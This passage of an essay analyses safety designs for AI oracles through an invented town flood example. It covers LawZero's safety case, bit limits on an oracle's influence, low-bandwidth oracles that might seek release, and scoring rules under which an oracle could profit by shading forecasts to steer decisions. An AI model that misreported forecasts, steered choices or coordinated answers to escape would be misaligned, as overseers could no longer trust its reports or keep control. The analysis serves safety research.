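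Whatever band the predictor reaches during training, its chance of being dangerous there is at most C_bad times the initial share, which is no larger than R_shell. The average over all the bands therefore cannot exceed that limit either. It is harder to show that the two factors are small.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian target is consequence-invariant | A proof from the definitions |
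| The bound holds if training enriches the dangerous share by at most C_bad | A proof |
| Unjustified confidence becomes rare with enough training | A proof that assumes the predictor converges on the target |
| R_shell is small | An informal argument about coordinated errors |
| C_bad is small | An informal argument from consequence-invariant training |
| The predictor understands questions as people intend them | An assumption that researchers can test |
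| An ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail | An assumption to check for each harm and each use |

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would usually require many errors in the same direction. The researchers imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 risky messages each. For that to happen, the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

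The researchers offer that number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption because one mistaken belief about how people become dependent on a chatbot could cause the guardrail to misjudge all 10,000 messages. A single common cause is far more likely than 10,000 separate errors. They concede that nobody has yet established that R_shell is small for a specific scenario. Testers could disprove the claim that it is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove it.

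The reasoning for C_bad is that training cannot directly find the dangerous predictors, because it depends only on errors and gradients, and the results of using an answer affect neither. Training could still concentrate on dangerous predictors by accident, if they shared some feature that training favours for other reasons.

The bound has limited bearing on a single menu. It concerns harms that require many errors or very large ones, but the levee's figure only has to rise from 0.60 to 0.63 to overtake the basin's. A predictor could make that mistake without being dangerous in the theorem's sense. The bound gives some reason to think that the oracle is not pursuing a long campaign across many towns. Whether this table is right depends on the oracle's accuracy, and the accuracy results assume enough data and computation without specifying how much that is.

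### Objections and replies

A predictor trained to be accurate might learn to make the world easier to predict. LawZero's researchers answer that training uses a fixed dataset, so nothing the predictor causes can improve its score. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a scheme across them.

As another safeguard, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to ask for predictions about an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no effect. Such predictions could be wrong about the actual world, where people react to forecasts. The newer design treats publication as an event with its own effects, so the question is, in effect, "if you were to answer 0.60, how likely would a flood be?" This separates building the levee from publishing a figure about it, as the commenter on Karnofsky's extract had wanted. Fornasiere and colleagues say that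 getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem. There could also be several answers that would each come true if published, which leaves the scaffold to choose among them.

A predictor might also acquire a goal by accident, even if nobody rewards it for having one. The reply is that a network with random settings has no coherent goals and neither does the Bayesian target, so any danger lies between those two points. A predictor that acquired a goal during training would have to distort many answers in a consistent way, which would raise its loss. The Explainer also puts reasons into words and the predictor rates each one, so a hidden motive should either appear in the explanations or make the ratings inconsistent.

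This reply is plausible but incomplete, because a network may contain information that never appears in its written answers. Researchers call getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge", and LawZero's researchers say they have solved only part of the problem. They also specify that the predictor should not start from an existing language model, which might already have absorbed human goals. Early versions may not meet these conditions. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the mathematics would probably not apply to the first rough systems, although he expected them to be good enough to help check other AI systems. A council that used one of those early systems as its oracle could not rely on the theorem.

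Critics also doubt that a system can understand the world well without acting in it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the best way to do science is to seek out information, and that observations alone cannot show which of two correlated things causes the other. It also warns that a plan for curing cancer might include building an AI agent, but this concern does not apply when the council writes the menu.

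The point about causes is more relevant, because every row of the flood table is a causal claim. One commenter on the essay replied that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes, so text contains a good deal of causal knowledge. The critic answered that a system relying on this would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. An index of every levee and basin that engineers have built and measured would still be very useful to the town.

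LawZero replies that the system can search, run programs and consult databases, provided that the scaffold controls these steps and the predictor receives only the results. But the system would not seek out an experiment on its own. Suppose two theories about the soil under the levee fit the evidence equally well, and one gives a 0.80 chance of avoiding serious flooding while the other gives 0.40. The predictor would average them and report 0.60. A few boreholes might show which theory is right, but the council would have to think of drilling them or ask what information would help. Karnofsky answered similarly in 2012, saying that a tool could explain why it needed more data and how to collect it. Leaving those decisions to people is somewhat slower and probably means learning less, but people still choose what to do.

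### A predictor inside a planner

The safety case acknowledges that its guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agentic system. LawZero adds that the guarantees do not by themselves cover larger agents built on top of it. In the interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, raised the old criticism that such an oracle would be too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio agreed that asking it about actions and goals produces a policy, and said that LawZero planned to build an agent in roughly this way.

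Bengio saw the main danger in using a powerful search to find actions that the predictor rates well. Neural networks always make some mistakes, so the search may find actions that look safe only because the predictor is wrong about them. A council comparing eight ordinary responses is unlikely to come across many such errors, but a program that tries millions of actions will find them if they exist. Bengio proposed having the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and training the part that chooses actions together with the part that checks them, so that the search does not exploit answers the checker rates as uncertain.

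This makes it important to distinguish agentic components from agentic systems. A component is agentic if it has goals of its own and the means to pursue them. A system is agentic if its parts together choose and carry out actions for a goal, wherever that goal comes from. *AI Safety* gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and other code compares those estimates with limits that people have set. The system acts on a goal, although the predictor may have none. *AI Safety* treats the boundary of a safety assessment as relative, so assessors can examine the predictor alone and then the whole system that contains it.

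Karnofsky, Tallinn, Yudkowsky and Bengio could therefore all accept that the council, its best-branch rule and the oracle together make a planner, and still disagree about whether the oracle has goals of its own. If LawZero's argument is right, the only goals in the arrangement are the ones that people put there, and the council can change them without changing the oracle. If the argument is wrong, the oracle may have its own preference about which response the town adopts.

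## How many bits of influence the answers carry

An oracle that preferred one of the town's options could act on that preference only through its answers, so its influence depends on how much information those answers can convey. Engineers measure information in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities.

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured the information in a message in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely messages the sender could have chosen. Adding one on/off relay to a device doubles the number of states it can be in, which adds one bit. A teletype machine with 32 symbols sends 5 bits per symbol, because 2⁵ is 32. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". This makes bits easy to count, but a message with serious consequences can contain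 as few bits as a trivial one.

### The ceiling for one menu

If the answers only settle which of *N* actions the council takes, they can carry at most log₂ *N* bits into the world. The town has eight responses, and log₂ 8 is 3. (This and the other calculations about the town are original arithmetic on its invented table.)

The table itself holds far more than 3 bits. A probability given to two decimal places can take 101 values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so each one holds about 6.66 bits and eight of them hold about 53. The best-branch rule maps each of the roughly 11 million billion possible tables to one of the same eight decisions.

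The other 50 bits affect the world only if somebody uses them. If the local newspaper prints the table, a family might read the figure of 0.41 for the movable barriers and decide against a house near the bridge. The 3-bit ceiling covers the council's choice but not the family's. To enforce the ceiling, the council could have a simple program read the table, announce the winning option and delete the rest.

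Even the council's choice may carry less than 3 bits. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. If *T* is the table and *A* is the action the town takes,

*I*(*T*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *T*).

Here *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty in bits about the action before anyone sees the table, and *H*(*A* | *T*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If all eight responses seem equally likely to win and the council always follows the best-branch rule, the result is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If people are 70% sure that the levee will win and think the other seven equally likely, the result is 1.72 bits.

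If the council doesn't always follow the table, the figure falls more than proportionally. Suppose all eight responses are again equally likely to win, but the council follows the table half the time and otherwise draws a response at random. The mutual information is then about 0.78 bits, well under half of the 3 bits for a council that always follows the table. How often real readers follow the top report would have to be measured.

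The ceiling also limits hidden messages. Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so people who see only the town's final choice can learn at most 3 bits about anything encoded in the table. That is too few for an oracle to use the choice to pass a blueprint to someone outside the council.

### What the town would have done unasked

If a town was about to build a levee anyway, a report that ranks the levee first has hardly influenced it. One way to account for this is to use the probability *q* that the town would have taken the action without the oracle, and to count the influence of the oracle's answers as log₂(1/*q*) bits. An action the town would have taken half the time counts as 1 bit, and one it would have taken an eighth of the time counts as 3 bits.

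This figure can exceed the ceiling. If the town had a 1% chance of building a storage basin, building one is a shift of 6.6 bits, even though the answers only picked one of eight options. The rest of the shift comes from the council's decision to consult a table and follow it, which was a large change for a town that rarely built anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used similar arithmetic to measure how strongly a process pushes the world towards a goal. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he proposed counting the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, dividing by the number of possible outcomes, and taking the logarithm of the inverse:

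bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least this good).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which reaching the second-best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits. It also suggests replacing the plain count of outcomes with the default probability of doing at least as well. For a council that wants dry streets, the plain count gives 3 bits for choosing the basin, 2 for the levee, and 0 for "change nothing".

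For the conservation trust that wants the valley to flood, the order is reversed and "change nothing" scores 3 bits. Yudkowsky's measure, unlike influence, depends on whose goal is used. If all eight responses were equally likely beforehand, a table that led the town to change nothing would carry 3 bits of influence, whether or not anyone wanted that result.

Either measure needs an estimate of what would have happened by default. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought finding the right default distribution was "the entire problem, basically". Council minutes, the engineers' earlier advice and the choices of similar towns would probably allow a rough estimate for a town, but for a decision without precedent, the number of bits would be largely a guess.

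### Repeated menus and free text

The upper limits on the answers' influence add up when the council asks repeatedly. If it refines the winning response through ten menus of eight entries, the answers can carry up to 30 bits, enough to pick one plan out of 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion), even though the council reads only 80 entries. Each yes/no question adds at most one bit.

The actual shift per menu may be smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines a common practice in which a language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers often use this formula for how far the selection moves the model from its ordinary output:

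ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For eight answers, the formula gives 1.20 nats, or about 1.74 bits. This is below 3 bits because the model could have produced an equally good answer without any selection. The formula works well when *n* is small compared with the number of answers the model could give, but it can greatly overstate the shift when *n* is much larger than that number. If the town's engineers drew up eight variants more or less at random, picking the best would shift the design by closer to 1.74 bits than 3.

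Free-text explanations remove the ceiling. A 1,000-character note in Shannon's simplified alphabet of 27 symbols, the letters and a space, can carry about 4,750 bits. Most strings of letters are nonsense, but even if ordinary prose carried only one bit per character, the note would carry 1,000 bits. More importantly, the council is no longer limited to eight reactions. A paragraph on why the levee ranks second could lead it to invent a ninth response, dismiss its engineer or telephone a particular contractor.

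### How much the oracle could change

The oracle can influence the town's decision without having any choice about what to report. If each response has exactly one correct figure and the oracle always gives it, the oracle has no discretion, but its answers may still determine what the town builds, which is up to 3 bits of influence. The same is true of a thermometer whose reading determines whether a doctor treats a fever.

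The oracle has discretion when the council would accept more than one figure. Suppose it can raise or lower any report by up to *d* without anyone noticing. It can then make a response win by raising that response's figure by *d* and lowering its rivals' figures by *d*, as long as the response's accurate figure is less than 2*d* below the best one.

| Response | Accurate figure | Gap below the basin | Shading above which it can win |
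|---|---|---|---|
| Storage basin | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Levee | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Wider channel | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Wetland | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| Pumps and drains | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.070 |
| Movable barriers | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| Clearing debris | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.145 |
| Change nothing | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.210 |

With *d* = 0.02, the oracle can make any of the top three actions win, so it has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of discretion. It could get the channel widened, for example, by reporting 0.61 for the channel and 0.60 for the basin, and leaving the levee at 0.60. With *d* = 0.04, it can also make the wetland win, which raises its discretion to log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

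An error of 0.02 would be very difficult to detect from results. An auditor would need about 2,400 independent outcomes to measure a success rate near 0.6 with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.01. Each outcome requires a town to follow the oracle's advice and then wait ten years.

The same calculation shows that if the oracle shades each report by at most *d*, the winner's accurate figure is at most 2*d* below the best. With *d* = 0.02, the town's chance of avoiding serious flooding is at most 0.04 lower than it could have been. But the limit applies only to the quantity the council asked about, so slight shading could still decide whether the town builds a basin that submerges the village upstream. Whether an oracle would shade its reports this way depends on its training.

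If the oracle could get any of three options chosen from each of ten successive menus, it could steer the town to any of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, final plans while distorting each report by only 0.02. Raising all eight reports by the same amount would mislead the council about its prospects but would not change what it built.

Rounding the reports gives some of the choice back to the council. To the nearest 0.05, the basin, levee and channel all become 0.60, so the council has to choose among them on other grounds, such as cost. A small change in one report can undo this, because raising the basin from 0.62 to 0.63 would round it to 0.65 and make it the sole winner.

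### Honest errors also select

Reports can favour the wrong response even if nobody deliberately distorts them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because picking the highest estimate favours options whose estimates happen to be too high, as well as options that are good.

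In this proof, the winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so the winner's overestimate is at least as large as the best option's. Since the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the winner's averages at least zero.

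*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* starts with a simple case in which three options have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors. The option with the highest estimate is then overestimated by 0.85 standard errors on average. With 30 options, the paper puts the figure at about two standard errors. The right-hand column below applies the same calculation to the town, assuming a standard error of 0.05 in each reported probability.

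| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate, in standard errors | Average overestimate for the town |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.24 |

The disappointment grows slowly with the size of the menu. But when the options really are equally good, chance errors alone determine the choice, so all 3 bits of influence the table carries would come from noise.

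The town's responses are not equally good, which reduces the disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. Their original paper put the disappointment at 0.22 standard errors when the spacing was one standard error. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007), they raised this to 0.54 after a reader's query led them to an error in the simulation.

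If the flood table gives the true chances and the oracle's reports have independent errors of 0.05, the basin would rank first only about 46% of the time, and the top-ranked action's reported chance would be better than its true chance by about 0.045 on average. The errors would also make it hard to detect an oracle that deliberately biased its reports by 0.02.

Errors shared by all the options do less harm than independent ones. If the oracle expects too little rain over the next decade, it will probably overrate all eight responses, and their order may hardly change. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's example of two equally good options, each equally likely to look too good or too bad by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option looks too good and is chosen. If the errors always match,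 that chance falls to 50%, and the chosen option is not overestimated on average.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and combine it with what one believed beforehand. Suppose the council knows that responses of this kind usually have chances around 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.10. It should then pull each report towards 0.47, and pull it further the less reliable the report is:

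adjusted figure = 0.47 + *h* × (report − 0.47), where *h* = 0.10² ÷ (0.10² + error²).

If every report has the same standard error, this adjustment lowers the winner's figure but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some reports are less reliable than others. If the levee's figure is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.02, and the basin's is 0.62 with a standard error of 0.10, the adjusted figures are about 0.595 and 0.545, so the levee ranks first.

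*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author published an overlapping paper a year after Smith and Winkler's, and that both papers used this kind of Bayesian analysis. Ben-Haim raises the practical objection that somebody has to supply the prior beliefs and the error sizes. A predictor that exactly matched LawZero's Bayesian target would need no further correction, because its answers would already include the adjustment. But a real network only approximates the target, so Bengio's worry about exploited errors still applies.

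A good record on ordinary questions does not remove that worry. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers from a leading management journal that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under decisions nobody had taken. Researchers often defended this on the grounds that the model was accurate and well calibrated, or that they had used separate data to choose the policy and to judge it.

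Bastani and colleagues tested these defences on a simulated programme that assigned refugees to cities, built so that no assignment could produce more employment than a random one. The usual method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. A model can be nearly right across the cases in its data but wrong about the unusual ones that an optimiser selects, and splitting the data does not remove errors that both halves share. Bastani and colleagues had also criticised an existing refugee-matching method, and the researchers behind it later established real gains using estimates that did not depend on such a model.

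*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise warns that optimisation can exploit the errors of a highly accurate model. For the town, this means an oracle whose forecasts of 0.6 come true 60% of the time across all the questions people ask it may still be too optimistic about the responses with the highest forecasts.

Repeated menus make the problem worse if each round relies on the same evidence. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and a program adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a small, fixed set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on questions the loop had never used. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

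Most rewrites after the first were harmful, so the loops had many chances to accept a harmful one that scored well by luck. Over whole runs, several stricter rules for accepting changes did no better than taking the version that appeared best. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 fresh questions was more useful. It removed the average bias from the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A council that had refined its basin through ten menus could similarly ask independent hydrologists to assess the original and final designs using data the oracle had not seen.

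### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke turn the limit on bits into a safety design, the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume that the machine may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one thing it could say would eventually persuade people to release it. They therefore let it answer only from a list that people have already checked. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

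People who want more general answers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Nobody can reliably make that estimate, and the limit would have to be very low to give much confidence. Armstrong and O'Rourke use 5 bits in an example, which is one character on Shannon's teletype. At that limit, the oracle could name one of the town's eight responses but could not print the 53-bit flood table.

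The oracle's reward must also depend only on its next answer. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions might give answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. So the council could safely treat the oracle's answers to ten menus as ten separate 3-bit answers only if each reward was settled before the next menu.

Splitting an answer between several oracles does not avoid this problem. Suppose people consider 5 bits safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half comes from a safe list of 32, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and one of them might be the message that gets both oracles released. If neither half can be judged without the other, each oracle has a reason to supply its part.

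Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend breaking a question into parts that people can verify separately, and finishing with each part before asking the next. That could work well for a mathematical problem. It would be impractical for the town if people had to wait to see whether the streets flooded to verify each answer, since ten menus would take a century.

The design also needs questions whose best answer stays the same after the oracle gives it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call these "top answer preserving", and test for them by checking whether the best answer would have been the same if the oracle had left the answer blank. "Which response would best prevent flooding?" probably passes, because the announcement does not affect the river. "Which response will the council adopt?" fails badly if the council does whatever the oracle names, because any of the eight answers would become true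 once given. The oracle could then choose any of them without saying anything false, which would give it 3 bits of discretion.

Finding useful questions that fit these limits takes some ingenuity. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, including $350 for the best question for the low-bandwidth design.

### Small messages with large consequences

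The obvious objection to counting bits is that they do not measure stakes. When a president has resolved to go to war if the answer is "yes" and stay at peace if it is "no", one bit decides whether the war begins. Yudkowsky himself describes a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it correctly removes one bit of uncertainty, as does setting the switch for a hall light.

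In control theory, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proves that each bit a controller learns about a system lets it reduce the system's uncertainty by at most one bit more than it could without observing the system. In the paper's simplest example, a system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A controller that learns the state, which is one bit of information, can put the system in state 0 every time, while one that doesn't learn it can't reduce the uncertainty at all.

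This does not answer the objection, because the theorem limits how much uncertainty is reduced, not how much anyone cares about the result. The large effects come from arrangements that people made before the message arrived. A short password can open an account holding a fortune because a bank has already built the account and the lock. Likewise, the answer to the president's question can have a large effect because the president already commands an army.

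The bit count is more useful once people have checked the menu. If the answers can only select one of eight responses, the town can do no worse than the worst of the eight, so the council can judge its risk by reading the list and removing anything it would not accept. It can do this without knowing how intelligent the oracle is or what its goals are. But if the council cannot tell what a response would lead to, a low bit count is weak evidence of safety.

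Counting bits also shows when a change in procedure has weakened that protection. A council that moves from one menu of eight responses to ten goes from 3 bits to 30, and adding a page of explanation to each forecast can raise the total to thousands. The council can then no longer check every outcome the answers might lead to, though it may feel that it is still asking about only eight responses at a time.

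## Whether the oracle has a motive or the room to steer the choice

A council that has checked its menu of responses knows the worst the town could end up with, but not whether the oracle will lead it to the best response. That depends partly on how people score the oracle. They can check only the forecast for the response the town adopts, so an oracle that seeks a high score has a reason to prefer some responses to others, even if it doesn't care whether the town floods.

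### Two actions and one score

Suppose a reader can take action A, which has a 0.6 chance of success, or action B, which has a 0.1 chance. The oracle knows both figures and reports a chance for each action. The reader takes the action with the higher reported chance, sees whether it succeeds, and scores the oracle as 1 minus the squared error of its report on that action.

| Report on A | Report on B | Action the reader takes | Oracle's average score | Reader's chance of success |
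|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 0.91 | 0.1 |

The false report on A doesn't lower the oracle's score, because the reader never takes A. The report on B is honest, so an auditor who checked every action the reader took would find accurate forecasts. B earns the oracle a higher score only because its outcome is easier to predict. The scoring rule is proper for either action alone, but it doesn't guarantee honesty when the reports also determine which action the reader scores.

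For an honest report of *p*, the average score is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* is one half. In the flood table, the storage basin would earn the oracle 0.764 and "change nothing" would earn it 0.84, the highest score available. To get that score, the oracle would have to report less than 0.20 for all seven other responses, and the town's engineers would probably object to such a low figure for a large basin. If it could shift each report by only 0.02, it could steer the choice only to the basin, the levee or the wider channel. The basin earns the highest score of those three, so the oracle would have no reason to lie.

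This happens because all three chances are above one half, where the outcome is easier to predict the more likely success is. Below one half, the oracle would score better if the reader chose an action less likely to succeed. A foundation choosing among research projects that each have a 5% to 30% chance of working would therefore face more risk from this scoring rule than the town does, since the oracle would score highest if the foundation funded the project least likely to work.

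### Decision markets

Economists encountered this problem in markets before anyone raised it about AI. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Robin Hanson dates his first post on decision markets to 25 April 1996. In such a market, a decision maker opens one betting market for each possible action, reads the prices as forecasts, picks an action and cancels the bets on the others.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who uses two markets, one for each developer, to decide whom to hire. The prices give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. Experts earn money by improving a price, so this one can profit only in A's market, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore does best by raising A's price to 70% and pushing B's below that, so that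 the manager hires A. The expert wants A hired because A's price is the one the expert can improve, regardless of which developer's outcome is easier to predict.

Othman and Sandholm first treated the problem formally in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They proved that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can make a single expert reliably honest about the best action. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it can be used without specifying which outcomes are good. Squared error and the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened are both symmetric rules. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats their example with the logarithmic rule. One action has a 50% chance of the good outcome and the other has a 25% chance. An honest expert scores −0.69 on average, while one who reports 20% for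 the better action, so that the other is chosen, scores −0.56.

Each of the following remedies drops an assumption of that theorem: that the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, that the score is symmetric, that there is only one expert, or that the real outcome determines the score.

### Sometimes taking the worse action

Chen and colleagues let chance into the decision. The reader gives every action some probability of being the one taken, and divides the score by that probability. If *d*(*a*) is the chance of taking action *a* and *s*(*a*) is the ordinary score for its forecast, the expert's expected total is

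sum over all actions of *d*(*a*) × *s*(*a*) ÷ *d*(*a*) = sum over all actions of *s*(*a*).

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing them and does best by reporting honestly on every action. Suppose the reader in the first example takes the action with the higher report nine times in ten and the other action the rest of the time. Honest reports now earn the expert 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 on average. Reporting A as 0.05 still makes the reader more likely to choose B, but it lowers the expert's average total to about 1.37.

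Chen and colleagues also prove that a scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being selected. The decision maker can give unwanted actions a small chance, but the smaller the chance, the larger the expert's score when such an action is selected. At a chance of 1%, the score is 100 times the usual size, and the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

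If the town gave each of the seven lower-ranked responses a 1% chance of being drawn and the basin the other 93%, its overall chance of avoiding serious flooding would apparently fall only from 0.62 to about 0.61. Keeping the promise to follow the draw would be harder. A council that has just read 0.62 for the basin and 0.20 for "change nothing" would have to leave the town unprotected if "change nothing" were drawn. If the oracle expects the council to draw again instead, it regains its motive to steer the choice. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit themselves to very bad actions, and that training an AI on very rare events takes a great deal of data.

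*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) keeps the best-branch rule but changes how forecasts are scored. The decision maker holds a private signal about the actions, and the experts are scored on how well they forecast that signal instead of the outcome. The town could commission an engineering survey of all eight responses, keep it sealed, and ask the oracle what the survey found. It could then score the oracle's forecast for every response against the survey, whatever it built.

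This needs a signal that is independent of the experts' information and that nobody leaks to them. It also brings the answers closer together. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, a signal is correct two times in three. With such a signal, an action with a 0.62 chance of success produces a favourable signal 54.0% of the time and one with a 0.60 chance does so 53.3% of the time, so the gap between the basin and the levee shrinks to a third of its size.

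### Giving the oracle a stake, or cancelling one

A firm can give an expert a reason to advise well by paying in shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* proves that this is essentially the only way to get both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast from one expert when the firm always follows the recommendation. In a simple version, an expert who recommends an action and predicts a success rate of *r* receives *r* shares for a total price of *r*²/2, and each share pays 1 if the action succeeds. If action A has a 0.6 chance of success and action B has a 0.1 chance, an expert who forecasts honestly earns 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.18 on average by recommending A and 0.005 by recommending B.

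Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the firm can, in this way, strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the recommended action's outcomes, their expected value. Suppose the best action leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability and a bad action leads to one bad outcome for certain. If the firm paid an expert for predicting the exact outcome by Brier's rule, a form of the squared-error score, the expert would earn 1 for recommending the bad action and 0.25 for recommending the best one. A council that also wanted reliable forecasts of cost and of displaced households could not just add a reward for each. It would first have to combine everything it cared about into one measure of value, which Hudson points out is often difficult.

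The scheme also gives the predictor an interest in the result. The oracle now does better if the town stays dry, or is at least recorded as dry. That breaks the rule of consequence-invariant training, which LawZero adopted to keep such interests out. Shares may well suit a human consultant, who has few other ways to influence a flood record, but they give a very capable AI the goal that its designers were trying to leave out.

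Boutilier considers an expert who already has a stake in the decision. In his example of the mayor's ceremony, the weather forecaster might receive a small kickback if the mayor books the banquet hall. Boutilier's compensation rule pays the forecaster a proper score minus the value of the kickback. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster's total reward depends only on the accuracy of the forecast.

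Suppose the mayor books the hall if the reported chance of rain is above 0.5, the forecaster's real estimate is 0.4, and the kickback is worth 0.2 on the same scale as the score. An honest report earns 0.76. A report just above 0.5 earns 0.75 plus the kickback, or 0.95. If the mayor deducts 0.2 from the score whenever she books the hall, the false report earns only 0.75.

The mayor has to know what the kickback is worth. If the mayor underestimates it by 0.02, the forecaster gains by lying whenever their real estimate is within about 0.14 of the threshold, since 0.14 squared is roughly 0.02. Boutilier proves general limits of this kind on how far an expert will misreport and how much the decision maker can lose. The limits tighten if the scoring rule penalizes errors more steeply near the threshold, where a small lie changes the decision.

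That is useful when a mayor can investigate a human expert's interests. With an AI oracle, the worry is usually a preference that nobody knows about, and people cannot deduct its value until they find it. His model also leaves out untested responses, so his rule does not deal with them.

### Two oracles in competition

Hudson's remedy adds another predictor. Each one receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals, so with two of them,

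score of the first = *s*(its report) − *s*(the other's report),

where *s* is any ordinary proper score for the action the reader takes. One predictor's gain is always the other's loss. If the reader takes an action that is easy to predict, both ordinary scores rise together and the difference stays the same, so neither predictor profits from the switch.

In the two-action example, suppose both predictors report 0.05 for A. The reader takes B and both score zero. If one predictor instead reports the honest 0.6, and the reader believes the more favourable forecast, the reader takes A. The honest predictor then gains about 0.30 at the other's expense, so lying together is unstable.

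The main theorem covers two or more predictors, as long as the reader believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that then looks best. In every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report, the reader takes the action that is actually best and all the predictors are honest about it. They have no reason to lie about the other actions, though small errors there go unpunished. A second theorem shows that any symmetric rule that achieves this must have the zero-sum form. Hudson concludes that an incentive for honest conditional answers is very unlikely to arise by accident.

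The conditions matter as much as the theorem:

- All the predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson leaves the theory for predictors with different information to later work.
- The predictors care only about their scores. Two copies of one model that both wanted the wetland could publish the same false table and score zero each, which is also what honesty would earn them.
- A reader who averages the forecasts gets the same guarantee with two predictors, but with three or more it needs further assumptions, such as predictors that can coordinate to expose one that lies.

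A reader who wants honest predictions for the runners-up can also add a little randomness to the choice. With competing predictors, the draw can leave out any action the reader would refuse to take, which removes the worst feature of Chen and colleagues' scheme. The town could draw among the basin, the levee and the channel, and leave out the option of changing nothing.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated reader usually favoured the actions that looked best. Hudson let the training signal pass through the reader's decision so that the model could learn to steer it. With no countermeasure, the model became very accurate about whichever action the reader took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and the reader's results stopped improving.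 Under zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the reader's results both kept rising.

In another test, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Training two slightly different versions of a model against each other removed the steering faster and more completely than cutting the link between the reader's decision and the training signal. Hudson suspects this is because the reader tried a wider range of actions. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a toy problem in which the experimenter, unlike the town, could see every true probability.

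### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

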